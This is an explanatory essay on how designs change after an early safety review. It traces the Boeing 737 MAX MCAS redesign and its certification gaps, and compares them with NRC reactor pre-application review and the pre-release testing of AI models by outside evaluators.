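# Design changes between early regulatory review and final approval, from the Boeing 737 MAX to AI models

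## What does it mean for a design to drift after an early safety review?

Design drift is change in a product, or in how people will use it, after a reviewer has studied it and before a regulator approves it or its maker releases it. Aircraft, nuclear reactors and AI models all drift because outsiders start examining them while their makers are still working on them. For aircraft and reactors, the reviewer is a regulator that can refuse approval. For an AI model, it is usually a government institute or independent organisation that tests the model for its developer or for the public.

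### Why reviewers look at unfinished products

Developers seek early review mostly to save time, because a regulator that first sees a novel reactor design in the application has to learn it while the applicant waits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors. Its staff draft *Pre-application Engagement to Optimize Advanced Reactors Application Reviews* (2021) proposed a review schedule at least six months shorter than the standard one for developers who completed a list of reports and meetings before applying. The design also "should not change significantly" between the early talks and the application, since a change could reopen points the staff had already resolved. The draft was not an official position, though the NRC later included an appendix on pre-application engagement in its interim guidance, *Review of Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Advanced Reactor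 Applications*.

That condition is hard to keep because a design early enough for such a review can still change, and the talks can take a long time. The reactor company NuScale spent more than eight years and $12 million in regulatory fees on them before its first application, according to *Industry Issues Guidelines for Advanced Reactor Regulatory Interactions*, a notice from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

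Evaluators of AI models have much less time. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from before its February 2025 name change, that its deepest assessments could take several weeks, and it described the pressure on testers when release is imminent. It was considering doing most of the testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the model due for release. The institute said that how to define this resemblance was an open scientific question.

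Starting early also lets reviewers influence the design. NRC staff ask to hear about unusual features in advance so that they can settle any regulatory problem before it holds up an application. The AI Security Institute similarly said that a developer who learns which attacks got through a model's safeguards can strengthen those safeguards before release. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits that developers use to prevent harmful use of a model.

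Some drift is the intended result of an early review. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats it as routine. *How it Works* (2026), the FAA's public guide to aircraft certification, includes correcting anomalies found in tests among the manufacturer's ordinary duties. Engineers change designs all the time, and many of the changes make the product safer. But the early reviewer studied only a description on paper, a prototype or, for an AI model, a checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights from some point in its training). Whether the reviewer's findings still hold depends on what happened afterward and on which of the early steps were binding.

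### The path for an aircraft

The FAA's guide divides the path into seven phases. The manufacturer first gives a familiarization briefing on the proposed aircraft and submits a formal application. The FAA then establishes the certification basis, the set of rules the design must meet. Next, the manufacturer drafts certification plans that state how it will show compliance with each regulation, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation, and the FAA evaluates the plans.

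During the test phase, the manufacturer supplies its engineering data and safety assessments. A system safety assessment lists how an aircraft system can fail, how severe each failure would be and why the risk is acceptable. FAA staff inspect prototypes and oversee flight tests, and the manufacturer fixes what goes wrong. At the end, the FAA issues a type certificate, which is its approval of the aircraft design. A separate production certificate covers manufacturing.

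A new version of an approved aircraft can take a shorter route to certification, through an amended type certificate. Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, a report for the US Congress, explains that the FAA may amend a certificate when changes to design, power, thrust or weight are not so extensive that they require a substantially complete new investigation. This route still typically takes three to five years, compared with five to nine for a new type, according to the FAA. The Boeing 737 MAX took the amended route, from an application in January 2012 to certification in March 2017, which left a long time in which the design could change.

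The FAA delegates some of this approval work to authorised employees of the manufacturer. Elias counted 13 manufacturers that had authority to certify the designs of their own products in March 2021, and reported that the FAA office that mainly oversees Boeing had about 40 staff. Legally, the manufacturer's employees act independently of their employer when they act for the FAA, but the person who first judges whether a change needs a new review may be paid by the company that made the change.

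The briefing binds no one, and the certification basis sets the rules, but the design can still change within them. The type certificate fixes the design, because each finished aircraft must then conform to it to get its own airworthiness certificate. Before the type certificate is issued, a manufacturer may change a great deal, provided that the evidence behind the certificate covers the final aircraft.

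### The path for a reactor

Reactor developers usually start with informal talks with the NRC. As part of these talks, a developer can send in a white paper on a technical or regulatory question and get the staff's observations back. The NRC's *Pre-Application White Papers and Technical Reports* states that this feedback contains no regulatory findings and that the developer cannot cite it later as pre-approval.

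One early step, the approval of a topical report, does carry over to the full application. A topical report deals with a single safety question that the staff can evaluate on its own, such as a method of accident analysis. The NRC's *Pre-Application Topical Reports* says that once the staff have approved a report, they will not review its subject again when the full application arrives, as long as the application meets every limitation and condition in their evaluation. Those limitations and conditions determine how far the design can change before the early approval no longer applies.

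After a company applies, NRC staff evaluate the design's safety and an independent advisory committee reviews it before the design can be approved. The approval can take two forms. In a standard design approval, NRC staff find that a reactor design meets the applicable requirements, but they do not issue a rule or give permission to build. A design certification approves a standard design through a formal rule. The NRC's *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Application Review* records that the staff approved the more powerful version of NuScale's module in May 2025, on an application the company completed at the end of 2022.

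Even a construction permit does not approve the safety of any design feature unless the applicant asks for that approval and the permit includes it, according to the NRC staff draft. The details of this process may soon change. In mid-2026, the NRC put forward a 553-page proposal to overhaul reactor licensing, described in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026).

### The path for an AI model

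A developer saves checkpoints while training a model and gives an outside evaluator access to one or more of them. The developer may then train the model further, add or adjust safeguards, write the standing instructions and connect tools. Users get the released system, which includes the weights, safeguards, instructions, tools and settings. At release, the developer publishes a system card, its own report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

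An evaluator may therefore test something quite different from the released system, sometimes by choice. The AI Security Institute asked developers for both the version they meant to deploy and a version without the training that makes a model refuse requests, so that it could measure the model's underlying capabilities. It called the result of such testing a snapshot and judged the science too immature for outside tests to serve as certification.

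US federal law does not require any of these steps before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had completed a framework for testing what advanced models can do in a cyberattack, and that the government was inviting laboratories to take part. The executive order behind it provides for government access of up to 30 days before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners. The order may not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or preclearance, according to a clause quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. The leading companies can also limit private evaluators' access and dispense with their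 evaluations, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September commits them to internal controls and outside auditors, but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* found that it has no legal force.

Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, contrasted this with aviation, saying that Boeing cannot certify its own planes as flight-ready. That slightly oversimplifies the process, because Boeing holds delegated authority for type, production and airworthiness certification, as Elias recorded. But the FAA can withdraw that authority and refuse the certificate, and no US agency has comparable power over an AI model.

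Two members of Congress introduced a bill on 10 November 2026 that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release, and again before they deploy a substantially modified version, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers could still go ahead if the government failed to finish its review in time.

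### What can change, and who hears about it

The maker of a hypothetical chemical plant pump sets its pressure limit at 10 bar and fits a relief valve that opens at 12. The casing would burst at about 30. In the failure analysis, the most likely fault is a leaking seal, which is rated "minor" because at 10 bar the fluid dribbles into a tray. After the reviewer accepts the analysis, the customer decides on a taller column, so the engineers raise the limit to 18 bar and reset the valve to 20.

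Four things have now changed:

- **The product.** The pump runs at 18 bar, and the casing's margin over the limit has dropped from a factor of 3 to about 1.7. The counterpart in an AI model is further training, which alters the weights.
- **Its safeguards.** The relief valve opens later. An AI developer might retrain a filter or loosen it.
- **Its conditions of use.** The pump feeds a taller column. An AI developer might open the model to a new group of customers, or let them fine-tune it (train it further on their own data).
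- **The assumptions of the safety analysis.** At 18 bar a leaking seal may spray across the room, and the "minor" rating rested on a dribble.

The assumption is the easiest of these to miss, because it can become false without anyone editing it or changing the product. The AI Security Institute included outside research that gives users a new way around a model's safeguards among the events that should prompt new tests. After such research, the model's weights and filters are the same, but the assumption that users cannot reach a certain capability is wrong.

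The NRC gave a similar list in the notice of a 2026 rule for companies that want to reuse an earlier government authorisation of a reactor. These companies must address any changes to the design, its functionality, the associated hazards, the site or the underlying safety assumptions. The site is a large part of a reactor's conditions of use. The list has no separate entry for safeguards, presumably because a reactor's protective systems are part of its design. A separate entry is useful for AI models because a developer can switch off a filter without changing the weights.

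The harm a change does depends a good deal on who is told about it. Suppose the pump's maker sends the new limit to the reviewer, who then carries out a review of changes. This second, narrower review covers only what differs from the version already reviewed and what those differences affect. The reviewer rechecks the seal, the casing and the valve, as well as the motor, which nobody altered but which now works harder. The reviewer asks for a spray shield, and the pump may end up safer than the original. This change was declared and reviewed, as was NuScale's increase in power.

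The maker may instead declare the new limit in a table of revisions, which the reviewer files without reviewing the change. Everyone involved can truthfully say that the reviewer had the number, but the accepted analysis still assumes that the fluid would dribble into a tray.

In the worst version, the engineers update the control software and tell the customer, but the analyst who rated the leak and the operator who stands beside the pump never find out. They needed to know, and they were left uninformed even though no one deceived them. Many other people know the new limit, perhaps including someone elsewhere in the regulator's office. That possibility matters for MCAS, the 737 MAX flight-control function whose safety documents were not kept up to date with its design.

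The 18-bar pump may be safe in all three versions, but there is evidence of its safety only in the version with the second review, because the analysis that the reviewer first accepted describes a pump that runs at 10 bar.

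## How did MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX change during development?

MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, is flight control software that pushes the 737 MAX's nose down by tilting a surface on the tail. Boeing originally designed it for a rare high-speed manoeuvre, but a year before certification extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes MCAS as evolving from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive".

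### Why the MAX needed it

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus A320. It believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the existing 737. The 737 sits low because Boeing designed it in the 1960s for airports where passengers climbed stairs and crews lifted luggage by hand. The engines of the previous model, the 737 NG, cleared the ground by 17 inches, compared with 29 on Boeing's 757. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing had to mount the new engines further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack.

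The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a point, beyond which the wing stalls. A stalled wing loses lift, and the aircraft starts to fall unless the pilot lowers the nose.

Pilots raise and lower the nose in two ways. Pulling or pushing the control column moves the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail. For a lasting adjustment, called trimming, the pilot presses a switch and an electric motor tilts the whole stabilizer. The stabilizer is much bigger than the elevators, so if it is far enough out of position, a pilot pulling on the column may be unable to hold the nose up.

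Under FAA rules, the control column must take a certain amount of force to pull as an aircraft nears a stall or turns hard. In its summary of the review that returned the MAX to service, the FAA (2020) explained that without MCAS the column would have felt lighter than the rules allow in a few such conditions. Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it chose software. As the angle of attack rises, MCAS tilts the stabilizer nose-down, so the pilot has to pull harder to keep the nose up.

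The House committee also described MCAS as protection against stalls, because engine thrust at a high angle of attack could pitch the nose up further. The two explanations are compatible, since an aircraft whose nose tends to rise on its own needs less pull from the pilot. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) gives a third reason, that Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like earlier 737s.

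MCAS works only in manual flight with the flaps up. Flaps are the panels that extend from the wings for takeoff and landing, so MCAS becomes available shortly after takeoff, once the crew has retracted them.

### From 0.6 degrees to 2.5

Boeing was testing MCAS in a simulator by November 2012. The system was originally meant to correct the column force in a high-speed wind-up turn, a high-angle-of-attack certification manoeuvre that airline pilots do not normally fly. It could activate only at high speed, and only when both the G-force and the angle of attack passed set thresholds. A Boeing requirements document from July 2015 limited the stabilizer movement to 0.6 degrees.

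The G-force threshold also gave some protection against a faulty sensor. A false angle-of-attack reading could not have triggered MCAS by itself in an ordinary climb, because the aircraft would not have been turning or pulling up hard enough to reach the threshold.

Test pilots then found that the MAX handled poorly as it neared a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, Boeing engineers presented a redesign to the programme's senior managers in Everett, Washington, who approved it. The date is based on two Boeing documents that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites: a manager's email of 1 April recording the decision, and a revision of the requirements document dated 30 March.

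The new version could activate at low speed and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing had apparently also removed the G-force condition. In the FAA's description of the software, MCAS activates when the angle of attack passes a threshold that varies with speed, with no mention of G-force.

The increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, a factor of about 4.2, had an aerodynamic reason. Control surfaces have less effect at lower airspeeds, so MCAS needs a larger movement to produce the same force. The force on a tail surface grows roughly with its angle and with the square of the airspeed. The square root of 4.2 is about 2, so 2.5 degrees at half the speed gives roughly the same force as 0.6 degrees at full speed. For a real approach to a stall, the redesign was therefore less drastic than the increase in angle makes it seem.

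When MCAS activates falsely, the nose-down push is unwanted from the start, and it grows if the aircraft gains speed with the stabilizer still out of position.

The larger movement also takes longer. MCAS moves the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so the full 2.5 degrees takes just over nine seconds, while the original 0.6 degrees would have taken just over two. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to an unexpected activation within four seconds. By then, the original version would have finished moving the stabilizer, but the redesigned version would have moved it about 1.1 degrees and would still be moving it.

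### When did MCAS come to rely on one sensor?

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. The certified version of MCAS read only one at a time and switched sensors from one flight to the next. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS had no second reading to check it against.

A Bloomberg analysis cited by the House committee counted at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment or birds damaged these sensors on US aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the MAX inherited the sensing system unchanged from the 737 NG. But the NG had no MCAS, so a bad reading could not trigger it.

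It is unclear exactly when Boeing decided that MCAS would rely on one sensor, because the House committee dates only the first recorded concern. On 17 December 2015, a Boeing engineer who also did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor or whether some checking took place. Reliance on one sensor therefore probably predates the low-speed redesign of March 2016, more than three months later. The redesign made that reliance much more dangerous, because a bad reading could now cause MCAS to move the stabilizer without the G-force condition being met.

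The March approval does not help date the changes to MCAS. The committee found that when Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the design, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

### How MCAS could activate again and again

In the certified version, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down once and then stopped. If the pilot used the electric trim switch to bring the nose back up, MCAS reset when the pilot released the switch. Five seconds later, if the angle-of-attack reading was still high, it moved the stabilizer nose-down again. A trim input of any length caused the reset, so a pilot who responded to the fault in the most natural way, by trimming the nose up, would trigger another activation.

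Each new MCAS command started from the stabilizer's current position, so the total error was the sum of the MCAS movements minus whatever the pilot had trimmed back. If MCAS makes its full 2.5-degree movement each time and the pilot restores 2 degrees, the stabilizer ends each cycle half a degree further nose-down. After ten cycles, it is 5 degrees out of position.

Two full MCAS activations with almost no correction between them could use up roughly all of the stabilizer's nose-down travel, depending on where the stabilizer started. Press reports put the full travel at just under 5 degrees. After the first accident, Indonesian investigators tested this in a MAX simulator and found that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations without any counter-trim.

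The earliest evidence the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites that MCAS could activate repeatedly is from a test flight on 13 June 2016, about eleven weeks after the redesign. The test pilot reported that MCAS had countered his attempts to trim during a low-speed manoeuvre. The engineer who had asked about the single sensor studied the flight data and saw that MCAS was making the aircraft oscillate. The design therefore allowed repeated activation by June 2016, but it is unclear whether the first version did.

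Boeing's engineers discussed the problem over the following days. One wrote, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. Another did not consider the problem a safety matter, but added that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up with the stabilizer badly out of position.

Participants in a meeting on 22 June agreed on a small change, raising the angle-of-attack threshold so that MCAS would stop interfering with trimming at that speed. They saw no need to redesign MCAS to handle a false sensor reading and planned no further flight tests.

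Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had judged repeated MCAS activation to be no worse than a single activation. That is true only if the pilot fully reverses each movement before the next begins, but a crew dealing with several alarms at once could easily reverse a little less each time.

### The version on the KC-46 tanker

Boeing had already used a more cautiously designed version of MCAS on the KC-46A Pegasus, a US Air Force refuelling tanker based on the 767 airliner. The tanker's MCAS took readings from at least two angle-of-attack sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation. Its power was limited, so pilots could counteract it more easily.

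Tanker pilots could also stop MCAS by pulling back on the column, but MAX pilots could not. The 737 has a switch that cuts off the computer's nose-down trim when the pilot pulls the column back. MCAS bypassed that switch because its purpose is to make the column heavier while the pilot is pulling, and the switch would have turned it off. The bypass left MAX pilots with less obvious remedies. They could oppose MCAS with the electric trim switches, or disable it by turning off the stabilizer motor with two cutout switches on the centre stand.

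Boeing knew how to build a version with these protections because it had done so for the tanker. It may not have been able to copy that version onto the MAX unchanged, since the two aircraft differ in shape, size and controls. But two of the protections, the second sensor and the limit of one movement, were in the version of MCAS that returned to service in 2020.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

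Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. Maintenance workers had recently fitted a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated, and nobody had detected the error. The sensor read too high. This single fault set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and made the airspeed and altitude displays wrong.

After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. It activated more than 20 times in about six minutes as the pilots tried to counter it. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 12 or 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

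The same aircraft had shown a similar fault on its previous flight. That crew used the cutout switches and continued safely to their destination. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the fault could diagnose it and handle it using existing procedures. This was a lot to infer from one success, given that the next crew to face the fault had crashed. The US National Transportation Safety Board later compared that flight with the two accidents and found that the pilots responded differently on all three flights, and that none of the responses matched what Boeing had assumed.

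Nine days after the accident, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. The MCAS software stayed the same.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi. A false angle-of-attack reading again triggered MCAS, which activated four times. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after satellite data and wreckage suggested a link between the two accidents.

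### The version that returned to service

The FAA approved a redesigned MCAS in November 2020. The table compares it with the two earlier versions, using the House committee's account of the first and mainly the FAA's account of the other two.

| | First version | Certified in March 2017 | Returned to service in November 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed range** | High speed only | High and low speed | High and low speed |
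| **Trigger** | G-force and angle of attack both above thresholds | Angle of attack above a threshold that varies with speed | Same threshold, but the angle must rise through it after the flaps are up and the aircraft is in manual flight |
| **Largest single movement** | 0.6° | 2.5° at low speed, less at high speed | 2.5° at low speed, less at high speed |
| **Sensors** | Probably one | One, alternating between flights | Two, normally compared with each other |
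| **Repeats while the reading stays high** | Unclear | Yes, five seconds after the pilot releases the trim switch | No |
| **Limit on total movement** | Unclear | None short of the stabilizer's own travel | MCAS shuts off while the column can still control the nose |

Boeing kept the 2.5-degree movement because the MAX still needed it to meet the rules on column force. Instead, Boeing changed what could trigger MCAS and how far repeated movements could add up.

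The new software compares the two sensors' readings and, if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for normal differences between sensors on opposite sides of the aircraft. When the sensors agree, the software takes their two readings and the last value it used, and passes the middle one to MCAS, so a reading that jumps around has little effect. For example, if the readings are 1 and 4 degrees and the last value was 2, MCAS gets 2.

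MCAS can still run on one sensor when the aircraft detects an electrical fault in the other sensor's circuit and discards its reading. If the remaining sensor then failed too, MCAS could make a single false movement of up to 2.5 degrees. The FAA considered two independent failures on one flight extremely improbable.

Pressing the trim switch now only pauses MCAS. It can resume when the pilot lets go, but its movements during one episode of high angle of attack cannot total more than one full command. MCAS resets only after the angle has fallen well below the threshold. The software also measures how far the stabilizer has moved since MCAS first activated, and shuts MCAS off while the pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone.

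The redesign also changed while the FAA was reviewing it. Boeing first revised the rules for activating and resetting MCAS, and the FAA then widened the review to the larger trim system that includes MCAS. Simulator tests revealed a possible failure in the flight computers' processors and memory, so Boeing added monitors that let each computer stop incorrect trim commands from the other. When a warning light came on incorrectly during flight tests of the new software, Boeing revised it again.

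This time the FAA delegated none of the compliance findings on the MCAS changes to Boeing, and it spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. The FAA's advisory board, whose members had taken no part in the original certification, made its approval conditional on eleven further items. One required Boeing to deal with the possible processor and memory failure.

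## Why did the changed MCAS not get a new safety assessment?

The redesigned MCAS did not get a new safety assessment because the FAA engineers who could have demanded one did not know how much it had changed. Since 2013, Boeing had presented MCAS as an addition to an existing system. After redesigning MCAS in March 2016, Boeing left the new low-speed function out of key certification documents. By January 2017, the FAA had delegated approval of the two safety assessments that covered MCAS to Boeing.

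Most of the evidence comes from three investigations. The Joint Authorities Technical Review examined the certification papers in 2019. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote its 2020 report, so the report's judgements about motive are more open to challenge than the Boeing emails it quotes. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2020) compiled a timeline without recommendations, then published an audit in 2021, *Weaknesses FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight 737 MAX*.

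### An addition to speed trim

The 737 already had a speed trim system, which moves the stabilizer automatically as the aircraft's speed changes. MCAS is technically part of that system, so Boeing could accurately call it an extension. But Boeing employees also wrote that they preferred that description because they wanted to limit cost and scrutiny.

On 21 May 2013, Boeing employees noted in a company database that every new "buzzword" cost Boeing and the airlines money through changed manuals and training. They suggested dropping the name MCAS and covering the function under "revised speed trim". In a 7 June summary of the discussion, an employee wrote that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to use the name only inside Boeing, to describe MCAS externally as an addition to speed trim, and to make their presentation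 to the European regulator consistent with that description. An authorised representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf, approved the plan.

Boeing had made level B pilot training a design objective for the MAX. The FAA grades the extra training that pilots need for a new version of an aircraft from level A to level E. Level B can consist of lectures or computer lessons, while level E requires a full flight simulator or an aircraft. In May 2013, Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, listed a change connected with MCAS among the risks to the level B objective.

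Boeing disputes the House committee's reading. In a September 2020 letter, its lawyers said that the team had decided to keep the name MCAS and that employees had repeatedly described MCAS to the FAA as "new". The committee replied that the same record also showed approval of the external wording. It acknowledged that no senior officials attended the meeting and that Boeing had told the FAA about MCAS.

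The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but the inspector general found that its engineers did not review the system in detail because Boeing had presented it as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions. The FAA relies on the manufacturer to identify significant changes from earlier models, and Boeing did not identify MCAS as one, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 issue papers on the MAX, which are documents that settle how a manufacturer will show compliance on a difficult point, but none dealt specifically with MCAS.

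### Why more movement did not trigger a new assessment

In 2019, an FAA spokesman said the low-speed change had not triggered another safety assessment because it did not affect what the agency considered the most critical phase of flight, high-speed cruise. He added that aircraft often need larger control movements at low speeds.

The argument has some basis in aerodynamics, since the larger movement at low speed produces roughly the same force as the original movement at high speed. If engineers had already analysed the high-speed failure and it was the worst case, a low-speed failure might not seem to need a separate analysis.

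But that comparison covers only a single movement of the stabilizer. It leaves out the repeated activations and the removal of the G-force condition. An aircraft that has just retracted its flaps also has much less altitude in which to recover than one in cruise.

One certification test assumed that the stabilizer moved at the speed of ordinary electric trim, which could hide the larger errors MCAS might cause. Boeing had to show that pilots could control the MAX with the stabilizer out of position. It used an error of 0.6 degrees, which ordinary trim produces in three seconds at 0.2 degrees per second. At the MCAS rate of 0.27 degrees per second, three seconds of false activation would produce an error of about 0.8 degrees, and a full low-speed activation would produce 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that Boeing had not used the faster rate, even though a failure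 could move the stabilizer that fast.

### What Boeing left out of the safety documents

When committee staff asked Teal who at Boeing should have told the FAA about a change to MCAS, he replied that the certification plans would have to be updated. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not added the low-speed function to those plans or to the preliminary system safety assessment, which engineers write while they can still change the design. The inspector general found that Boeing submitted no documents to the FAA detailing the 2016 change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020).

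The documents the FAA did receive made MCAS hard to understand. Many were revisions of papers for the previous model, the 737 NG, and Boeing had scattered its description of MCAS across several of them. The FAA's review after the Lion Air accident concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the full system from the safety assessment alone.

The FAA received only a summary of the functional hazard assessment, which rates the severity of each possible failure. Boeing kept the detailed analysis and important assumptions in internal "coordination sheets". The summary arrived when the FAA was about to authorise official flight tests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered this much too late for the agency to influence the design.

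#### The ten-second finding

Those coordination sheets contained a simulator result. On 1 November 2012, a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues about tests in which the stabilizer ran away during a wind-up turn, the high-speed manoeuvre for which Boeing first designed MCAS. One pilot, with help from a colleague, recognised the fault and reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to reach the switches that cut off the stabilizer motor, and judged the result "catastrophic".

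The engineer asked whether pilots who knew about MCAS would react quickly enough to justify rating the failure as "hazardous". He wrote that the alternative was to assume some pilots would react too slowly and raise the rating to "catastrophic". The "hazardous" rating depended on pilots knowing about MCAS, but Boeing later removed it from the pilots' manuals.

Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six coordination sheets between 2015 and 2018, including the 30 March 2016 revision that raised the limit on stabilizer movement to 2.5 degrees. At least four authorised representatives prepared, reviewed, approved or received copies of the sheets. The House committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA, and Boeing said it was under no specific requirement to share the result. The result showed that the severity of the failure depended on an assumption about reaction time, although one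 pilot's slow reaction in one simulated failure could not show how often airline pilots would take that long. The assessment that Boeing submitted to the FAA left out key assumptions about how pilots would react.

#### Why the rating mattered

The FAA calls a failure catastrophic if it is expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Under guidance quoted by the committee, no single component's failure should be able to cause a catastrophic failure. The certified MCAS read one sensor at a time, so a catastrophic rating would have given Boeing a strong reason to add a second sensor or change the software.

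Boeing instead used the "hazardous" rating in its safety assessment, which requires a probability of no more than one in ten million. It reached that figure partly by counting how rarely the aircraft would fly in the relevant conditions, which it put at one in a thousand:

0.001 (aircraft in the relevant conditions) × 0.0001 (MCAS fails) = 0.0000001

With that factor, the failure itself could be as likely as one in ten thousand. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the factor came from guidance for choosing flight tests and that using it this way was not standard practice. The factor is also hard to defend for the redesigned MCAS, because a false reading could activate the software in normal flight.

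### How the FAA delegated the safety assessments

The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification to Boeing as the process went on. It initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, or about a third, although the Joint Authorities Technical Review put the initial share at about 40%. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91.

The FAA had originally kept the approval of both safety assessments that covered MCAS:

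- **The stabilizer assessment.** The FAA decided in April 2015 to keep this approval for itself. Boeing submitted a revision in November 2016, eight months after the redesign. The FAA accepted it in December and delegated the approval to Boeing.
- **The flight computer assessment.** The FAA kept this approval until January 2017, when it stamped a revision "rejected" because some information needed correcting. At the same time, it delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. It certified the aircraft in March.

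Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020), recounting the inspector general's timeline, likewise reports that the FAA reserved the right to review MCAS and then delegated the final approval late in the process.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had few people to do the work itself. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted 24 engineers among the office's 45 staff, with two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, while Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people. The panel thought that extensive delegation could be safe with enough FAA involvement. On MCAS, however, the FAA knew too little to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate.

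Boeing's procedures also discouraged its representatives from taking their concerns to the FAA. A representative who had difficulty with a subject had to try to resolve it inside Boeing first. Representatives could contact FAA engineers directly only with technical questions about a documented FAA method, and they then had to submit a summary of the conversation. The panel found signs of undue pressure on representatives, although it did not link that pressure to a particular decision about MCAS.

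### Who knew about the redesign?

The Boeing engineers' presentation of 30 March 2016 included an "FAA Communication Plan", under which Boeing and FAA pilots would try the redesigned software in a simulator around 13 June and fly it around 11 July. The Columbian reported that the FAA's test pilots knew about the change that summer.

Certification engineers and the officials who approve the level of pilot training told the inspector general that they were unaware of the revision to MCAS, Courthouse News reported. Several of the engineers first received a full explanation of how MCAS worked during an internal FAA review that began in January 2019, after Lion Air flight 610 had crashed, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

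The gap immediately affected the pilots' manual. The managers approved the redesign at 8:00 a.m. on 30 March, according to the House committee's timeline. At 11:16, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed an FAA official asking permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and training material. Boeing argued that MCAS operated only far outside the normal range of flight. The official agreed, and later told investigators that he or she had not heard about the changes to MCAS, according to Insurance Journal.

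The House committee could not determine whether Forkner knew about the redesign when he sent the email, although the timing, three hours after the meeting, looks suspicious. It also could not tell whether Boeing removed MCAS from the manuals as deliberate deception or through poor judgement. In either case, the FAA board that evaluated pilot training did not fully understand MCAS, so it could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn.

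| | What they knew | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| **FAA test pilots** | MCAS now worked at low speed | Boeing's ten-second result |
| **Key FAA certification engineers** | Boeing was adding MCAS to the speed trim system | The redesign |
| **FAA official who approved the manual change** | Boeing's description of MCAS as outside normal flight | The redesign |
| **At least four Boeing authorised representatives** | The ten-second result, which was in sheets they handled | Unclear |
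| **Boeing's chief project engineer** | The low-speed redesign, which he approved | The reliance on one sensor and the repeated activation |
| **Airline pilots before the Lion Air accident** | Little or nothing from Boeing's manuals | How MCAS worked |

### Did Boeing and the FAA follow the process?

Boeing maintains that it told the FAA and foreign regulators "on numerous occasions" that the final design had changed to cover low speeds. It also points out that FAA staff watched the expanded MCAS operate during certification flights. The House committee accepts that some communications with the FAA included the new operating range. Boeing's defence is therefore partly right, since some people at the agency knew about the redesign. But a test pilot flying the new software does not replace an engineer rechecking its failure analysis.

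After the Lion Air accident, the FAA's office for overseeing Boeing examined how MCAS had been certified. In a draft dated 8 February 2019, which the FAA never finalised, the office found gaps in the information Boeing had provided but no "noncompliances". Because Boeing had not given the FAA all the critical and current records, the committee took the lack of noncompliances as evidence that the rules themselves were inadequate.

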